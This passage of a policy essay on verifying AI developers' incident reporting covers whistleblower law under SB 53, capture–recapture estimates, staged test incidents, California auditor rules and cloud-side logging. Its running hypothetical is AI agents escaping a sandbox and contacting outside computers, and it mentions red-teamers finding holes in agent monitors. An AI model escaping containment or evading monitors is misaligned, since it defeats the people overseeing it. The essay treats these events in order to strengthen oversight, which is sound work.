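The restrictions on talking to employees could keep assessors from learning about incidents. Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR story, quotes Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale, who points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An engineer who never files a ticket about an escape may well mention it to a colleague there. If an employee who isn't on the approved list approaches Apollo's team, OpenAI has to be involved before any substantive conversation, which would deter an employee who had something to reveal.

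OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that nobody has yet set standards for this kind of work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, it also describes the pilots as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord. The Accord's signatories are due to hire an external auditor by the end of 2026.

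The assessors did win the useful right to describe the limits on their work. Transluce will report what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such rights an essential part of Apollo's agreement. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI declined to confirm something. A regulator could use a list of refusals to decide where to look next.

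### Whistleblowers

An employee who knows about a hidden incident can reveal it without any audit, and SB 53 gives such employees some real protection. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that a developer may not retaliate against any employee who tells the authorities, with reasonable cause, that the developer has broken the law, such as by failing to report a critical safety incident. If an employee sues over retaliation, the burden of proof shifts to the employer. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and brief their boards on the disclosures every quarter. SB 53 also forbids contracts that stop covered employees from making protected disclosures, according to the California Legislature's digest of the bill.

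These rules would do little for A's engineer. The escape was not a critical safety incident, so her employer almost certainly broke no law by staying silent about it, and she would have no violation to report. SB 53 also protects warnings about lawful conduct, but only if they concern a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk and come from "covered employees", those responsible for managing the risk of critical safety incidents. LawAI thinks the courts may have to decide who counts as a covered employee.

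These rules also wouldn't protect her for calling B. The recipients SB 53 names for covered employees are the state Attorney General, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues with the power to investigate, not rivals.

The law protects only employees from retaliation, which leaves out the contractors that laboratories often use for safety testing and the companies that evaluate models. An employee needs only good faith to use the internal channel, but if somebody later exposes and punishes her, she has to show reasonable cause to claim protection. The state can fine a developer at most $10,000 per violation for retaliation, compared with SB 53's maximum of $1 million for other breaches, although a lawsuit could cost the developer far more.

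Lawmakers could close the biggest gap without changing the whistleblower rules, by widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include losses of control that hurt nobody. Failing to report one would then be a violation, and any employee who reported that violation would be protected.

People may not speak even when the law protects them. In October OpenAI fired three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI disputes this. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni says former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, an engineer deciding whether to tell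 an assessor about an escape would probably think of the dismissals.

### Victims, receipts and the incidents on neither list

Victims can report an incident without the developer's permission. If the owner of one of the nine computers that A's agents contacted complained to a regulator, the regulator could check whether A had reported the same event. But the owner would first have to notice the requests and then work out whose agents had sent them. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to attribute agents to their developers, which would help the owner identify A.

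A clearinghouse could help establish whether A had passed a report on. It would number and date each report and send A a receipt. An auditor could then ask for the receipt for every ticket that met the trigger, and A could not claim to have sent a report earlier than it did. If the clearinghouse also recorded delivery, B could not deny having received the report. The auditor would still have to start from the tickets, because there is no receipt for a report that A never sent.

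The capture–recapture method that researchers used for amputations in Michigan could also give a rough estimate of a developer's missing incidents. Suppose a developer reports 30 incidents in a year, outsiders find 20 on their own, and 10 are on both lists. The developer therefore reported half of the incidents that outsiders found. If it reported half of all incidents, the total is:

30 × 20 ÷ 10 = 60

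The two lists contain 40 different incidents between them, so an estimated 20 are on neither.

The estimate is too low if the same incidents are easy for both sides to notice. Suppose there were really 150 incidents, of which 50 left obvious public traces. The developer reports 25 of the obvious ones and five of the other 100, for a total of 30. Outsiders find 20, all of them obvious, and the developer has reported half of those, or 10. The counts are again 30, 20 and 10, so the formula again gives 60, but the developer has reported only a fifth of its incidents.

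Developers can also inflate the overlap by admitting to an incident after outsiders expose it, as OpenAI did with the German wiki. The auditor should leave such late admissions off the developer's list. But if researchers don't look for incidents that a developer has already published, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

With numbers this small, a few disputed matches change the estimate a lot. An overlap of eight would give 75, and an overlap of 12 would give 50. Both lists must also count the same kind of event, which makes it hard to compare the 27 incidents OpenAI had published with the more than 80 it described to California.

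### Planted incidents

An auditor can also stage an incident herself. With the consent of one or two people at A, she could run a program that behaves like an agent and sends harmless requests from the sandbox to a computer she owns. She would then see whether A's monitors noticed, how the staff classified the event, and whether a report reached the clearinghouse in time. Because she knows how many incidents she staged, she can tell how many went unreported. If she stages ten and receives six reports, she can trace where the process failed for each of the other four.

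Ten tests give only a rough answer. A developer that reported 74% of such incidents would still have about a 5% chance of reporting all ten. The tests also cover only the kinds of incident the auditor thought to stage. Someone at the clearinghouse has to know about the tests, or B will try to fix a fault that doesn't exist.

Planted incidents are better at revealing carelessness than concealment. Engineers may not know that an event is a test, but executives who suspect it is one have every reason to report it promptly. Reporting a test won't hurt the company, whereas reporting a real escape could lose it customers and lead to a lawsuit.

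There is no public sign that anyone has tested an AI developer's reporting in this way, but METR has tested the first step. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents and found several new vulnerabilities. METR has run a similar exercise at OpenAI. Neither exercise shows what happens after a monitor raises an alert.

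### California's new rules for auditors

Governor Newsom signed two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a register of auditors, and from 1 January 2029 only those on it may sell or conduct "covered" AI audits in California. SB 813 adds a voluntary credential for auditors who can show expertise in AI risks. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Newsom later brought some deadlines forward and that the register should now open in 2027, although it gives both May and December as the month.

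AB 1405 sets fairly strict independence rules for auditors. An auditor may not review its own earlier work or have a financial or business interest that would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the past 12 months, was responsible for its subject at the company. A June version of the bill, summarised by CalMatters, also barred auditors from negotiating for a job with the company during an audit and from punishing their own whistleblowers.

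But neither law requires a developer to have an audit, so a developer can still "simply grade its own homework", which Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, said industry could not do (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). The main incentive to commission an audit is that a court may treat one done under SB 813 as relevant, though not conclusive, if somebody sues over harm that a model caused. Illinois went further in July by requiring third-party audits of large frontier developers (MLex, 2026).

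A covered audit in California examines the internal controls that a company needs to comply with state law. An auditor could therefore test whether A's controls would catch and report a critical safety incident under SB 53, but would have no particular reason to look for incidents that fall short of that definition, such as A's escape. A wider trigger would also give auditors more incidents to look for.

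### Who pays, what it costs and what stays secret

Developers choose most of their own evaluators and sometimes pay them. Anthropic will fund Accenture's work directly, and the two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025. In an open letter on minimum conditions for evaluators, more than 200 researchers argue that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the laboratories they assess. If Accenture's work counted as a covered audit, it might not meet AB 1405's independence rule.

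METR and Transluce avoid part of this problem by refusing payment from OpenAI for these assessments, though both accept free computing and still depend on OpenAI for access. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions, but admit that they worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redacting the report. Their admission shows that an unpaid auditor may still feel pressure to be gentle.

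Representative Ro Khanna has suggested that auditors report to an independent federal agency instead of to Altman or Amodei, according to The Standard. An agency could also choose the auditors and pay them from a fee on all large developers, so that no developer could reward a friendly auditor or drop a difficult one. This would require a law and enough auditors who don't expect to work for an AI developer next, who may be hard to find. Two people who worked with Singer, Ziosi and colleagues on their report about SB 53 have since joined AI developers, one at Anthropic and the other at OpenAI.

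Cost is a weaker objection, at least for the largest companies. The METR inquiry used about $400,000 of computing credits in six days. SB 53 defines a large developer as one with annual revenue above $500 million, and $400,000 is 0.08% of that. A small laboratory would be much less able to afford this, so a regulator might ask it only for tamper-evident logs and an occasional search of them.

Developers have a better argument for secrecy when the information an evaluator needs to judge a risk is also information a rival would want, which is often the case. Anthropic and OpenAI have discussed having their own staff observe embedded evaluators, and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. The second measure would protect secrets, but it would also stop an evaluator who had seen a faulty sandbox at one laboratory from recognising the same fault at another.

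Charnock and colleagues propose that developers publish summaries of information about the models they use internally, and give the sensitive details only to regulators and trusted third parties. This should work even better for checks on incident reporting, because the published result can be short. An auditor could write "We read 400 tickets, and A should have reported three more of them" without revealing anything about how A trains its models, and give the three tickets to the regulator. The public would still have to trust her judgement, which is another reason she shouldn't depend on A for her next contract.

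### Incidents nobody detected

If a developer's monitors and logs both missed an AI system's escape, an auditor won't find it by reading the developer's records. The auditor can stage incidents to estimate how often the monitors miss them, but only for the kinds of incident the auditor thinks to stage. Regulators could also set a minimum standard for logging, so that a developer that kept no useful records would be in breach whether or not it had hidden anything.

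The best remedy is a record kept by someone other than the developer. A's cloud company could log the connections leaving A's test machines, keep the log for, say, a year, and let an auditor compare it with A's own. The auditor would see that A's agents had sent 212 requests to nine outside computers over a weekend in November, even if A had logged none of them. The cloud company would not need to know what the requests contained. But its log would show nothing unusual if the agents had broken into another of A's own machines and stayed there. The check would also not work for a laboratory that ran its own data centre, because no cloud company would have a log of its connections.
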